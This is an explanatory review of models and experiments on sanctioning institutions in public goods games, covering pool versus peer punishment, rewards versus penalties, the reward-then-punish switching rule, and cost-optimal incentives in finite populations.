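In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) had 238 first-year students in Vienna play 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. In each round, a student could join a game without punishment, a game with peer punishment or a game with a punishment fund, or could stay out. A contribution of 1 unit became 3 units for the others in the same game. The fund charged a fee of 0.5 units, and each student who paid it raised the fine by 1 unit. In nine groups the fund fined only defectors, and in the other nine it also fined cooperators who had not paid the fee.

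Six of the nine groups with second-order fines settled on the fund, and the other three on peer punishment. Of the nine groups without second-order fines, three settled on peer punishment and six never settled. Students who joined the fund game paid the fee in 3,155 of 3,174 decisions when non-payers faced fines, and in 54 of 1,149 when there were no such fines. Over all games, students contributed in 88% of decisions in the groups with second-order fines and 49% in the groups without them.

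The experiment did not confirm that pool punishment leaves people poorer. In the groups with second-order fines, the average payoff was 4.46 in the fund game and 4.49 under peer punishment. Each student started a round with 3, so full cooperation would have given 4.5 with the fund and 5 with peer punishment. The fund game came very close to its maximum, while peer punishment fell well short of its own, and 16% of decisions in the peer punishment games were to free-ride. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether students behaved like the imitators in the models. After each round, students saw what every strategy in their group had earned and had 15 seconds to decide. Of the 2,850 decisions to switch, 71% were to a strategy that was then earning more.

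### Voting for a tax and moving to one

Hilbe and colleagues let players decide which funds would fine non-payers, whereas Traulsen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues made that choice themselves. Hilbe and colleagues' 125 students in Kiel played in groups of five, with the same contribution, multiplier and income from staying out as in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment. Players could pay a tax to set up an authority. One taxpayer was enough to establish it, and the fine was €1.00 per offence. Before deciding whether to contribute, everybody learned whether anyone had paid the tax.

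The students first tried both versions. In the ten rounds that Hilbe and colleagues analyse from this stage, 61% cooperated and earned €0.63 on average when the authority fined only defectors. When it also fined tax evaders, 97% cooperated and earned €0.86. Second-order fines raised earnings in this experiment but had lowered them in Traulsen and colleagues' groups, because the fund cost less in Kiel. Each taxpayer in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment paid €0.50 a round, so five paid €2.50 in total. In Kiel the taxpayers shared a fixed cost of €0.75, so each paid less as more people contributed, and five paid €0.15 each. A fully taxed group could therefore earn at most €0.90 each in Kiel, compared with €0.55 in the other experiment.

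For the last 15 rounds, the students chose between the two versions. In ten groups they could switch versions each round and played only with those who had made the same choice. In 15 groups they voted once by secret ballot, and the majority's choice applied to everyone for all 15 rounds.

Twelve of the 15 voting groups chose the authority that fined tax evaders. In the treatment where players moved between authorities instead of voting, at least half the members chose it in the first round in only two of ten groups, although all ten groups had earned more under it before. Over the 15 rounds, voters spent 80% of their time under this authority and earned €0.86 on average, while movers spent 36% of their time under it and earned €0.64. The movers' use of it rose from 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five, but the delay lowered their earnings. Some said afterwards that they had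 hoped everyone would play fair and make punishment unnecessary. Only one voting group, and none of the ten moving groups, cooperated throughout without taxes.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest two reasons why voting helped. A choice that lasts 15 rounds encourages people to think ahead, and a vote binds everyone, so a player who accepts a tax knows that the others will pay it too. Because the ballot had both features and free movement had neither, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. It also did not test authorities that abuse the power the vote gives them.

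### From free-riding to tax evasion

People who fine free-riders rarely fine those who fail to punish, yet most of the Kiel groups voted for an authority that fines both. Hilbe and colleagues attribute this to two effects of delegating punishment. An authority collects its tax in advance, so anyone can see who has not paid. Once it exists, pursuing tax evaders as well as defectors adds little to its costs, only €0.05 for the whole group in their experiment.

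Delegation also ends the regress of punishing those who fail to punish. Among peers, fining a defector and fining someone who spared a defector are separate acts, and a player can do the first and leave the second to others. Under pool punishment, a single tax pays for both. A taxpayer can withhold support for punishing evaders only by not paying the tax, and the authority already fines non-payment. The authority can therefore fine free-riding on enforcement, which peers could seldom detect, in the same way as a failure to contribute.

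## Rewards compared with penalties under an outside institution

In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012) assume an outside authority that collects an entry fee from every participant and never fines cooperators, so neither second-order free-riding nor antisocial punishment can occur. They do not explain how the authority arises. They ask whether it should spend its budget on rewarding cooperators or punishing defectors.

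Rewards and penalties lead to different outcomes when the targets share a fixed budget. If every target received the same incentive θ, choosing one over the other would not affect behaviour.

### One budget, many targets

The game is again the "others-only" public goods game, with groups of five, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, so a player always gains 1 by withholding. The authority sets aside s per player, or 5s per group. It divides this sum equally, either among the group's cooperators as rewards or among its defectors as penalties. Each unit spent changes a player's payoff by one unit.

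The average reward follows from a simple count. If x is the share of cooperators, a group of n contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ, and only then does the authority pay out ns. There are nx cooperators per group on average, so each receives

s(1 − (1 − x)ⁿ)/x.

This is close to ns when cooperators are rare and falls to s when everyone cooperates. The average penalty is

s(1 − xⁿ)/(1 − x),

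which is s when everybody defects and ns for a lone defector. Cooperators do better than defectors when the average reward or penalty exceeds the contribution c.

Rewards and penalties have the same two thresholds, c/n and c, which are 0.2 and 1 in this example. Below c/n, defection takes over because even the whole group budget, used on a single target, is too small to make that person cooperate. Above c, cooperation takes over because the incentive is large enough even when everyone shares it. Between the thresholds, the long-run outcomes are as follows.

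| Budget per player (s) | Rewards | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | everyone defects | everyone defects |
| 0.25 | 11% cooperate | all cooperate if more than 89% do at the start, otherwise none |
| 0.5 | 48% cooperate | all cooperate if more than 52% do at the start, otherwise none |
| 0.8 | 80% cooperate | all cooperate if more than 20% do at the start, otherwise none |
| 1.2 | everyone cooperates | everyone cooperates |

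Rewards shrink as cooperation spreads, so the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors wherever it starts. Penalties grow as defectors become rarer, which favours whichever behaviour is already common. With a budget of 0.5, rewards lead to 48% cooperators whether the population starts with 40% or 60%. Penalties reduce cooperation to zero from the 40% start and raise it to 100% from the 60% start.

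A population of defectors therefore keeps defecting under penalties unless the authority has a budget above c. Under rewards, the authority can start cooperation at low cost but cannot make it complete. In the 48% mixture, the average reward equals the contribution, so the authority pays 0.48 per player every round for as long as it maintains the mixture. Once penalties have produced full cooperation, the authority has no one to fine, although it must still be ready to fine defectors.

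### Letting players leave

Sasaki and colleagues then let players stay out and earn 0, while participants pay an entry fee of 0.5. Without incentives, the population cycles through cooperation, defection and non-participation, as described earlier for peer punishment. With penalties, any budget above c/n ends the cycle and leads to full cooperation from any starting point. The option to stay out cuts the budget needed to guarantee full cooperation from c to c/n, which is a fifth as much in groups of five.

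With a budget of 0.25, a compulsory game must start with 89% cooperators to sustain cooperation. If players can opt out, a population of defectors leaves the game, because each defector pays the entry fee, loses another 0.25 in penalties and ends with −0.75, while players who stay out get 0. Occasionally a few players try the game again. If nearly all of them happen to be cooperators, they earn up to 1.5 each and others copy them.

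Defectors can still spoil this recovery, because the authority's budget grows with the number of participants. A lone defector saves 1 by not contributing but loses only 0.5 to the penalty in a group of two, compared with 1.25 in a full group of five. If defectors multiply before the groups fill, players leave again and the cycle restarts. Eventually the groups fill first, and from then on a new defector earns less than the cooperators. With a budget above 0.5 per participant, the penalty exceeds the saving even in groups of two.

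In his 2013 paper, Sasaki proves that no lasting mixture of cooperators, defectors and non-participants can form. He contrasts the result with models of compulsory games in which random fluctuations determine the outcome. In those models, the population typically settles on the outcome it can reach from the wider range of starting points, which would be defection at a budget of 0.25.

The saving is in the budget per round. Sasaki and colleagues note that just above the minimum the population can swing violently between the three behaviours before it settles, but they do not count the rounds of cooperation lost during those swings. The result also depends on penalties that weaken as the number of defectors grows. It still holds if the authority punishes only one defector as an example, or if each case takes up time that the authority could spend on the next one. With a fixed fine for every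 defector, there would be no gap between c/n and c for opting out to close.

Letting players opt out does little to make rewards more effective. At a budget of 0.25, the compulsory game settles at 11% cooperation, and participants earn −0.16 on average after the entry fee. If they may leave, they do, and cooperation falls to zero. With budgets above about 0.28, players in the mix of cooperators and defectors earn more than they would by staying out, so they remain, but the share of cooperators is the same as in the compulsory game. Full cooperation still requires a budget of 1.

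Penalties with an exit option work well if staying out of the agreement also means staying out of the game. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma in a population of 100, where players can first commit to cooperate and the authority rewards those who keep the commitment or punishes those who break it. Rewards produced more cooperation in most cases, except when both the budget and the cost of committing were low. A player can refuse to commit and then defect without penalty, whereas rewards give those who commit an advantage over those who refuse. In the optional public goods game, a defector who leaves can no longer exploit anybody.

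### The switching rule

An authority could reward while cooperators are rare and punish once defectors are. Suppose it divides one budget among all the targets in a large population, with s per player as before. If it rewards, each of the cooperators gains a·s/x, where a is the efficiency of rewards. If it punishes, each defector loses b̂·s/(1 − x), where b̂ is the efficiency of penalties. Either change improves the relative position of cooperators by the same amount as it moves a payoff. Rewards are therefore the better use of the money when

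a/x > b̂/(1 − x), that is, when x < a/(a + b̂).

If rewards and penalties are equally efficient, the authority should reward cooperators until half the population cooperates, then punish defectors. If a penalty has 1.5 times the effect of a reward per unit spent, the authority should switch when 40% cooperate.

Splitting the budget between rewards and penalties does not help. If a fraction w goes to rewards and the rest to penalties, cooperators gain w·a·s/x + (1 − w)·b̂·s/(1 − x) relative to defectors. This is a weighted average of the two effects, so it cannot exceed the larger one. The best policy spends the whole budget on rewards first, then switches entirely to penalties. Chen and colleagues derive this policy and call it "first carrot, then stick".

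The combined incentive is weakest at the switching point, where a budget of s has an effect of (a + b̂)s. Cooperation spreads from any initial level if this effect exceeds the payoff gap d, so the authority needs a budget above d/(a + b̂). Rewards alone require a budget above d/a, and penalties alone require one above d/b̂. If rewards and penalties are equally efficient, switching between them halves the budget needed for either alone.

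In Chen and colleagues' model, the authority has a separate budget for each group, so no one can receive a larger incentive than the only target in a group would. When rewards and penalties differ in efficiency, this cap moves the point at which the authority should switch from rewards to penalties. With b̂ = 1.5a, the switching point is 38% instead of 40% in groups of five, and 20% in groups of two. If penalties are more than n times as efficient as rewards, the authority should punish from the beginning. If they are equally efficient, the switching point is 50% for any group size. The switching point never depends on the budget or the public good's multiplier, so an authority that is unsure about either can still apply the rule.

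Chen and colleagues use the standard game, in which contributors get back a share of what their own contributions produce. With groups of five, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 2, the payoff gap is 0.6. The table gives the smallest budget per player for three tasks when both efficiencies are 1.

| Task | Rewards only | Penalties only | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a few cooperators spread among defectors | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
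| Protect full cooperation from a few defectors | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Reach full cooperation from any start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

At budgets between 0.12 and 0.31, the switching policy can start cooperation and can protect it once it is widespread, but it cannot take a population from the first stage to the second. At a budget of 0.2, a population that begins with a few cooperators stops at 26% cooperation, the same level as under rewards alone. Cooperation becomes universal only if more than 74% cooperate at the start.

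### What it costs to start and to restore cooperation

Chen and colleagues calculate two totals for the authority's spending, assuming a population of 10,000. The establishment cost is what it spends to turn a population of defectors with a single cooperator into a fully cooperative one. The recovery cost is what it spends to restore full cooperation after a single defector appears.

Recovery costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much under rewards as under penalties or the switching policy, and the ratio grows in proportion to population size. With one defector in a well-mixed population of 10,000, only about one group in 2,000 contains anyone to punish, but every group contains cooperators to reward. Establishment costs are about the same under penalties as under rewards, or slightly higher, and substantially lower under the switching policy. All three policies take a similar time, so the savings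 do not come from slower conversion.

The comparison covers one takeover and one lapse, but not the cost of holding a target for a long time. It is still a strong argument against paying rewards to a population that already cooperates.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a grid of 100 by 100 players. Each player takes part in five overlapping groups with the nearest neighbours and sometimes copies one of them, usually one who earns more. The authority applies the switching rule separately to each group. When the grid started with one cooperator and the budget was 0.22, rewards alone produced scattered clusters of cooperators with defectors among them and never full cooperation. In their example of penalties alone, with a budget of 0.75, a solid cluster of cooperators grew until it covered the grid.

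On the grid, the switching policy reached full cooperation with a budget of 0.22, which would leave cooperation stuck at 31% in a well-mixed population. Rewards created small clusters of cooperators. In neighbourhoods where a majority cooperated, the authority began to punish, which removed the defectors inside the clusters and helped the clusters expand. Chen and colleagues call the punishment phase a "booster stage". An authority that observed each neighbourhood also established cooperation more easily than one that knew only the average for the whole grid.

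The ranking of the three policies held when the size of the population and the neighbourhoods changed, when players or the authority made errors, and when everyone was charged equally for the budget. The sudden switch was also cheaper and worked under more conditions than a gradual scheme, in which the share of the budget spent on rewards equals the share of cooperators. But the gradual scheme is a weak comparison, because it punishes most when defectors are common and rewards most when cooperators are common, which is the reverse of the best order.

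### The case for rewards

Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019), in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, compare the average payoff of the population after everybody has paid for the authority, instead of the measure used so far, how much cooperation the authority gets for its budget. They argue that groups with a high income survive, and that more cooperation does not always mean more income. Under a system of fines, players pay for the authority and then lose the fines as well, whereas rewards return what they paid in. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous rewards promote cooperation*, likewise describe punishment as materially wasteful for society.

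Dong and colleagues use groups of four, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 2, which gives a payoff gap of 0.5 and a payoff of 1 for full cooperation. Each player pays s to the authority every round, even when there is nobody to reward or punish. The long-run results below are for s = 0.25 and no mistakes.

| Use of the budget | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 46% | 0.43 |
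| Penalties only | 100% | 0.75 |
| Two thirds rewards, one third penalties | 100% | 0.92 |

The mixed scheme does best because most of the money goes back to the players and the rest deters defection. A cooperator in a fully cooperative group receives 0.17, and a lone defector would lose 0.33, which together equal the gap of 0.5. With a budget of 0.5 or more, rewards alone keep everyone cooperating, and all the fees return to the players. Dong and colleagues find that rewards are also best for budgets too small to change behaviour, since fines would only make defectors poorer.

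The second and third rows assume that the population has already reached full cooperation. Under the mixed scheme, two defectors in the same group would split the penalty, and it would no longer deter them. Any appreciable number of defectors therefore causes cooperation to fall to about 39%.

Dong and colleagues also add mistakes, so that players sometimes choose at random instead of copying players with higher payoffs. With an error probability of 0.01, the finely balanced mixture loses its high payoff and the other schemes keep their ranking. With a probability of 0.1, rewards give the highest average payoff at every budget. At s = 0.5, penalties keep 93% of players cooperating and rewards only 71%, but the average payoff is 0.30 under penalties and 0.70 under rewards. Penalties keep lowering the average payoff in that case because mistakes create new defectors to fine in every round.

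An error probability of 0.1 is large in this model because imitation is fairly weak, so random choice has a comparable influence. How far the result applies depends on how often people defect by accident compared with how quickly they copy success, and on where the authority's money comes from. The players in this model fund the authority, so rewards cost them nothing overall. An institution that has to raise its budget elsewhere would get 71% cooperation from rewards at a cost of 0.5 per player and 93% from penalties at no more than 0.5, so it might well choose penalties.

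### Evidence from people

Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, tested the predictions about opting out on 144 students in Brescia. The students played in groups of six that changed every period. Helping cost 10 units and gave the other five members 20 units in total. After ten introductory periods, in which helping declined, the students played ten more under one of six conditions. Some could leave the game for a period at no cost, and the experimenters fined some 5 units for not helping or paid them 5 for helping.

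The table shows the results of the last ten periods.

| | No incentive | Fine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped, compulsory game | 15% | 55% | 32% |
| Helped, among participants in the optional game | 21% | 45% | 49% |
| Stayed out of the optional game | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Units gained, compulsory game | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| Units gained, optional game | 21 | 15 | 72 |

Fines worked better than rewards when everyone had to play, but the option to leave seemed to help rewards and weaken fines. Bravo and Squazzoni had expected the opposite, based on Sasaki and colleagues' model. The 45% figure for fines with an exit leaves out those who stayed away, and the players' earnings imply that only about 38% of all decisions in that condition were to help. Less cooperative players left more often, as predicted, but cooperation did not become dominant after they left. Bravo and Squazzoni think that rewards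 combined with a free choice led players to expect others to cooperate.

However, the experiment does not test the claim that opting out lowers the necessary budget to c/n. Every defector paid a fine of 5, half of what a player saved by not helping, regardless of how many others defected. In the model, an authority with a budget of 5 per player would take 30 from a lone defector in a group of six. A fixed fine of 5 cannot make helping the better choice in a group of any size, so the replicator model predicts no lasting cooperation with or without an exit. Cooperation did decline over time in all six conditions. The evidence is also thin, with one session of 24 students per condition. The interaction between rewards and exit was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but the one between fines and exit was not quite (p = 0.065).

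Players earned more under rewards partly because the experimenters paid for them. Of the 72 units that players gained under rewards with an exit, about 24 came from the rewards and 48 from helping. In the compulsory game with fines, helping produced about 55 units, and the fines took away 22. Not counting the rewards, players would have earned more under fines if the experimenters had returned the money to them.

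Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) provide more general evidence in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments. They expected both incentives to promote cooperation. Punishment worked better when the same people kept playing together than when groups changed after every trial or people played only once. This makes no difference in the basic replicator model, because its players always meet at random and react only to payoffs, but in a lasting group punishers can recover some of their costs, as in the quorum example.

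People also switch between incentives, but for a different reason from the authority in the model. Chen and colleagues review a handful of experiments that offered both rewards and punishment. Players rewarded or punished each other in most of them, and a team leader did so in one. Punishment usually raised contributions more than rewards did. Players preferred to reward at first but soon turned to punishment, typically while contributions were falling. Team leaders were more likely to switch if they had often seen members contribute nothing. Under the model's switching rule, an authority should instead punish when cooperation is common and return to rewards if it collapses.

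Chen and colleagues leave open whether punishing when defection is widespread is a human error or a sensible response to conditions outside their model. One such condition may be how punishment is funded. Under a fixed budget, fines become weaker when there are many defectors, but in most laboratory games they do not.

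## The cheapest uniform incentive in a finite population

Chen and colleagues' switching rule divides a fixed sum among the targets. Duong and Han instead fix the incentive per target, θ, and look for the value that keeps the long-run frequency of cooperation at or above a required level ω at the lowest total cost. Reward and punishment both have an efficiency of 1 until the mixed scheme below, so an incentive of θ costs the institution θ.

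### The smallest incentive that reaches the target

In a population of N players, i of whom cooperate, one randomly chosen player may copy another in each round. The number of cooperators rises by one if a defector copies a cooperator and falls by one if a cooperator copies a defector. The two pairings are equally likely, so only the copying probabilities differ. Under the Fermi rule they are 1/(1 + e^(−β(θ − d))) and 1/(1 + e^(β(θ − d))), respectively. An increase is therefore e^(β(θ − d)) times as likely as a decrease, whatever the number of cooperators.

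For a process that moves one step at a time, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is the product of these step ratios over all N − 1 mixed states:

ρ_C/ρ_D = e^(β(N − 1)(θ − d)).

The population spends its time in the two uniform states in the same ratio. A target of ω requires the ratio to be at least ω/(1 − ω), and taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient incentive:

θ₀ = d + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β).

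The first term cancels the defector's advantage and on its own produces 50% cooperation. The second term is the extra incentive needed to raise cooperation above 50%. The table gives θ₀ for the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 in a population of 50, where d is 1.04.

| Target ω | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | none needed | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
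| 90% | 5.52 | 1.49 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 10.42 | 1.98 | 1.13 | 1.05 |

For any target above one half, θ₀ falls as β rises, because players copy higher-paid players more reliably and a smaller advantage is enough. The preprint, Duong and Han's *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (2021), states the opposite, that θ₀ increases in β for targets above one half and decreases for targets below. The published article and the group's later papers repeat this statement. The formula is correct, and so are the plots in the preprint's supplement, which show that the extra payment needed for a higher target shrinks as β grows.

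When the payoff gap changes with the number of cooperators, Duong and colleagues (2025) use the same formula with the gap's average over the mixed states.

In the right-hand columns of the table, 99% cooperation costs hardly more per head than 50%, so a small error in the incentive can greatly reduce cooperation. Suppose β is 1 and the institution wants 99% cooperation, but underestimates the payoff gap d by 10%. It will pay 1.03 instead of 1.13, and the population will cooperate 38% of the time. At β = 10, the same mistake leaves almost no cooperation. An institution that pays exactly θ₀ therefore needs to know d very accurately.

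### What one takeover costs

The total bill depends on how long the population spends with each number of cooperators. Duong and Han start the process with a single mutant, a lone cooperator among defectors or a lone defector among cooperators, each with probability one half. They follow it until everybody behaves alike again. The expected cost is

E(θ) = Σ (expected rounds with i cooperators) × (bill per round with i cooperators),

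where the sum runs over i = 1 to N − 1. The bill is iθ if the institution rewards and (N − i)θ if it punishes.

The population changes slowly when nearly everyone behaves alike, because the chosen pair then rarely contains both types. With i cooperators, the number of cooperators changes in a round with probability i(N − i)/N², so each visit to that state lasts N²/(i(N − i)) rounds on average. In a population of 50, that is 51 rounds with 1 or 49 cooperators and 4 rounds with 25.

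Multiplying the length of a visit by the reward bill gives N²θ/(N − i). A visit to the state with one cooperator costs 51θ, and a visit to the state with 49 costs 2,500θ. Most of the money therefore goes to populations that are already almost fully cooperative. If the process visited every state once, the total would be

N²θ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)).

The sum in brackets grows like ln N and equals 4.48 for 50 players, so the total is about 11,200θ. Penalties cost the same in total, but their expensive visits are to states where most players defect.

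The expected number of visits to each state depends only weakly on the incentive. It is exactly one if θ equals d or β is zero. If θ is well above d and β is large, a lone cooperator's descendants pass through each state once on the way to fixation, while a lone defector disappears almost at once. The average over these two starting points is about half a visit for most states. So the cost always grows as N² ln N. Doubling the population from 50 to 100 raises it by a factor of about 4.6 when θ equals d.

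Part of this growth comes from how the model counts time. The institution pays every target after each round, in which one member has a chance to imitate another, and a larger population needs more rounds before everybody has had a turn. If the institution paid once every N rounds instead, its total cost would grow as N ln N, and the cost per member only as ln N.

### Rewards below the gap, penalties above it

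At the same θ, rewards and penalties change behaviour in the same way, so they differ only in cost. Duong and Han prove that rewards cost less when θ < d, penalties cost less when θ > d, and the two cost the same when θ = d.

Their formula for the expected time in each state shows why. Writing u for e^(β(θ − d)), the expected number of rounds with i cooperators is proportional to

(A + u^(i − 1)) / (i(N − i)),

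where A = 1 + u + … + u^(N − 2) is the same for every i. The A term treats i and N − i alike, so it adds the same amount to both bills. The other term adds time in highly cooperative states if u is above 1, that is, if θ exceeds d. Those are the states in which rewards have many recipients and penalties have few targets. If θ is below d, the extra time falls at the other end.

Penalties are cheaper than rewards for any target above 50%, because such a target requires an incentive larger than d. Duong and Han state this result for small β, where θ₀ is also the cheapest incentive, but it holds for every β because penalties cost less than rewards at every θ that would meet the target. For targets below 50%, rewards are cheaper when β is small.

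In a population of 50, rewards cost at most 1.22 times as much as penalties at the same θ, and the ratio stays below 1.33 in a population of any size. Rewards that are only a quarter more efficient than penalties would therefore be cheaper for 50 players, even for a target of 99%. This applies only to the costs that the formula counts, which arise while the population moves from one uniform state to the other.

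### When paying more costs less

Raising θ increases each payment, but it can also shorten the time during which the institution has to pay. Near θ = d, neither behaviour has much of an advantage, and the numbers drift up and down. A larger incentive ends the contest sooner. In a very large donation-game population, Duong and Han show that the cost approaches

½N² ln N · θ(1 + e^(−β|θ − c|)).

The bracket is 2 at θ = c and drops towards 1 on either side. If β is small, it drops so gradually above c that the rising θ outweighs the drop, and the total cost keeps rising. If β is large, the bracket falls to almost 1 within a narrow range, and the total cost falls with it.

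Duong and Han call the change from one pattern to the other a phase transition. For a finite population, write the cost as θ times a function h of x = β(θ − d). The cost falls with θ where the proportional fall in h is greater than the proportional rise in θ. Rearranged, this condition reads

βd > F(u), where F(u) = −h/h′ − ln u

and h′, the rate of change of h with x, is negative. The lowest value of F, called F*, depends only on the population size and the type of incentive. The critical selection intensity is β* = F*/d. For rewards, F* is 10.93 with 3 players, 6.65 with 4 and about 3.15 with 50. In the donation game with b = 1.8 and c = 1, this makes β* equal to 5.75, 4.15 and 3.04. The public goods game from the first section has a smaller gap, 0.449 with 50 players, so its β* is about 7.

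Up to β*, the cost always rises with θ, so θ₀ is the cheapest incentive that meets the target. Above β*, the cost rises to a peak at some θ₁, falls to a low point at θ₂ and then rises again. If θ₀ is above θ₂, the institution should pay θ₀. Otherwise it should pay whichever of θ₀ and θ₂ has the lower total cost. The proof that there is only one such dip covers populations up to a certain size. Duong and Han checked the proof's condition numerically up to 100 players and conjecture that it always holds.

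These thresholds are high for a population that imitates imperfectly. A player who earns 1 less than another switches with probability 0.95 at β = 3.04 and 0.997 at β = 5.75. For weaker selection, paying the minimum is also the cheapest policy.

### Three players, step by step

The smallest case that Duong and Han work out has N = 3, b = 1.8, c = 1 and β = 10. The payoff gap is 1 + 1.8/2 = 1.9. The institution uses rewards and wants 70% cooperation, so

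θ₀ = 1.9 + ln(0.7/0.3)/(2 × 10) = 1.94.

There are only two mixed states, with one cooperator and with two. The expected cost simplifies to

E(θ) = (9θ/4) · (5 + (4u − 1)/(1 + u + u²)), with u = e^(10(θ − 1.9)),

and the function that decides whether the cost can fall is

F(u) = (u + 1)(5u + 4)(u² + u + 1) / (u(4u² − 2u − 5)) − ln u.

The smallest value of F where the denominator is positive is 10.93, at u = 4.30. (The main text of the preprint prints half this denominator, which does not reproduce 10.93. Its supplement has the correct version.) Dividing by the gap gives β* = 5.75, and β = 10 is well above that. The low point of the cost curve is at the larger solution of F(u) = βd = 19, which is u₂ = 13.4. The corresponding incentive is

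θ₂ = (ln u₂)/β + d = 0.26 + 1.9 = 2.16.

| | θ₀ = 1.94 | θ₂ = 2.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rounds with one cooperator | 4.13 | 2.57 |
| Expected rounds with two cooperators | 4.74 | 4.64 |
| Expected number of rewards paid | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Total cost | 26.4 | 25.6 |
| Long-run cooperation | 70% | 99.4% |

Each reward is 11% larger under θ₂, but the institution pays 13% fewer of them. It spends 3% less in total and gets almost complete cooperation instead of 70%.

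The cheapest reward is 2.16 for any target ω between about 50% and 99.4%. For a target of 25%, the smallest reward that meets it, θ₀, is 1.85 and costs 23.6, so the institution should pay θ₀. For a target of 99.9999%, θ₀ is 2.59, which is past the low point of the cost curve at 2.16, so θ₀ is again the best choice.

The saving is larger in larger populations. With 50 players and the other values unchanged, a target of 90% gives a θ₀ of 1.04 and a total cost of about 11,700. Raising the incentive to 1.27 cuts the total cost by a fifth, to about 9,500. It also widens the margin above the payoff gap from less than 0.005 to 0.23, so a small error in estimating d would no longer ruin the scheme.

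### Paying for whichever is cheaper

*Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2023) lets the institution choose between reward and punishment in every round. With the efficiencies a and b̂ back in the formulas, rewarding all i cooperators costs iθ/a and punishing all N − i defectors costs (N − i)θ/b̂. The institution pays the smaller amount. This changes only its costs, so the long-run frequency of cooperation and θ₀ are the same as before.

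The institution rewards cooperators while their share is below a/(a + b̂) and punishes defectors above that. Chen and colleagues found the same switching point for a fixed budget shared among everyone, where switching makes each incentive larger for the same money. Here it makes an incentive of the same size cheaper.

The mixed scheme never costs more than rewards or penalties alone, because in every state it uses whichever of the two costs less. It reduces to rewards alone if they are at least N − 1 times as efficient as penalties, and to penalties alone if they are at least N − 1 times as efficient as rewards. Otherwise it is strictly cheaper than either.

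The mixed scheme's saving depends on the population size. Rewards alone are expensive because the population spends a long time in states where nearly everyone is rewarded, and penalties alone are expensive because it spends a long time in states where nearly everyone is penalized. The mixed scheme avoids both expenses, and its cost grows as N² instead of N² ln N. When rewards and penalties are equally efficient, one visit to every state costs about 3,400θ in a population of 50, compared with 11,200θ for either instrument alone. This is a saving of about 70%, which rises to about 80% with 1,000 players.

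The mixed scheme also has a phase transition. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, Duong and colleagues calculate a β* of 3.67 for three players, 2.34 for four and 2.08 for five. They prove the result only for equal efficiencies, but their numerical work suggests that it holds for unequal ones.

In the three-player example with b = 1.8, β = 10 and a target of 70%, the formulas give the following costs for the three schemes.

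| Scheme | Cost at θ₀ = 1.94 | Cheapest θ | Cost there | Long-run cooperation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 26.4 | 2.16 | 25.6 | 99.4% |
| Penalties | 25.2 | 2.22 | 21.0 | 99.8% |
| Mixed | 17.2 | 2.19 | 15.6 | 99.7% |

Raising the incentive above the minimum helps much more with penalties than with rewards. With a larger penalty, the population spends more time in states with few defectors to fine, while with a larger reward it spends more time in states with many people to reward.

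The scheme requires the institution to know how many people cooperate in each round and who they are. An institution that can count cooperators could also stop paying once there are enough of them, which is the policy in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*.

### The payments that the formula leaves out

The expected cost covers only rounds in which cooperators and defectors are both present, although with rare mutation a population spends nearly all its time with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. In each round of full cooperation, an institution that rewards every cooperator pays Nθ, while one that punishes every defector pays nothing. When the target level of cooperation is high, the formula therefore omits almost all the cost of rewards but almost none of the cost of penalties.

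Duong and colleagues defend the omission by saying that their results cover an intermediate timescale, long enough for one behaviour to take over but too short for the next mutant to appear. That suits a one-off campaign, but ω is a long-run frequency, averaged over many mutants and takeovers, so the model minimises a short-run cost subject to a long-run target.

Including the missing rounds changes the three-player result. In the long run, the average cost per round is Nθ times the share of time everyone cooperates for rewards, and Nθ times the share of time everyone defects for penalties. The table gives these averages for very rare mutation, when the cost of transitions is negligible.

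| Long-run cost per round | θ₀ = 1.94 | θ₂ = 2.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 4.08 | 6.44 |
| Penalties | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Mixed | almost 0 | almost 0 |

For rewards, the larger incentive is now 58% more expensive instead of 3% cheaper. Both the size of each reward and the share of time in which everyone receives it rise with θ, so θ₀ is the cheapest reward that meets the target for every value of β. For penalties, the advantage of the larger incentive grows. A fine of 2.16 costs almost nothing in the long run because the population hardly ever returns to full defection.

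The comparison between rewards and penalties changes even more. In the population of 50 with β = 10 and an incentive of 1.27, the cost function gives a cost of about 9,500 for rewards and 7,800 for penalties. Suppose a mutant appears once in 10,000 rounds, which is rare enough for the formulas to apply. Between mutants, an institution that rewards everyone would spend about 640,000, and one that punishes would spend about 80.

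The omission is correct if the institution suspends rewards when the last defector disappears and resumes them as soon as a new one appears. Its cost would then be the one Duong and Han calculate. Suspending rewards does not affect what happens next in the model, because nobody can imitate a different behaviour in a uniform population. But the institution would have to notice the first defector immediately, and cooperators would have to keep cooperating without rewards until then, as the model's players do apart from rare mutations.

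The mixed scheme does not need this reading. It uses punishment when everyone cooperates and rewards when everyone defects, so there is no one to punish or reward. It therefore costs nothing in either uniform state, and the formula omits no cost.

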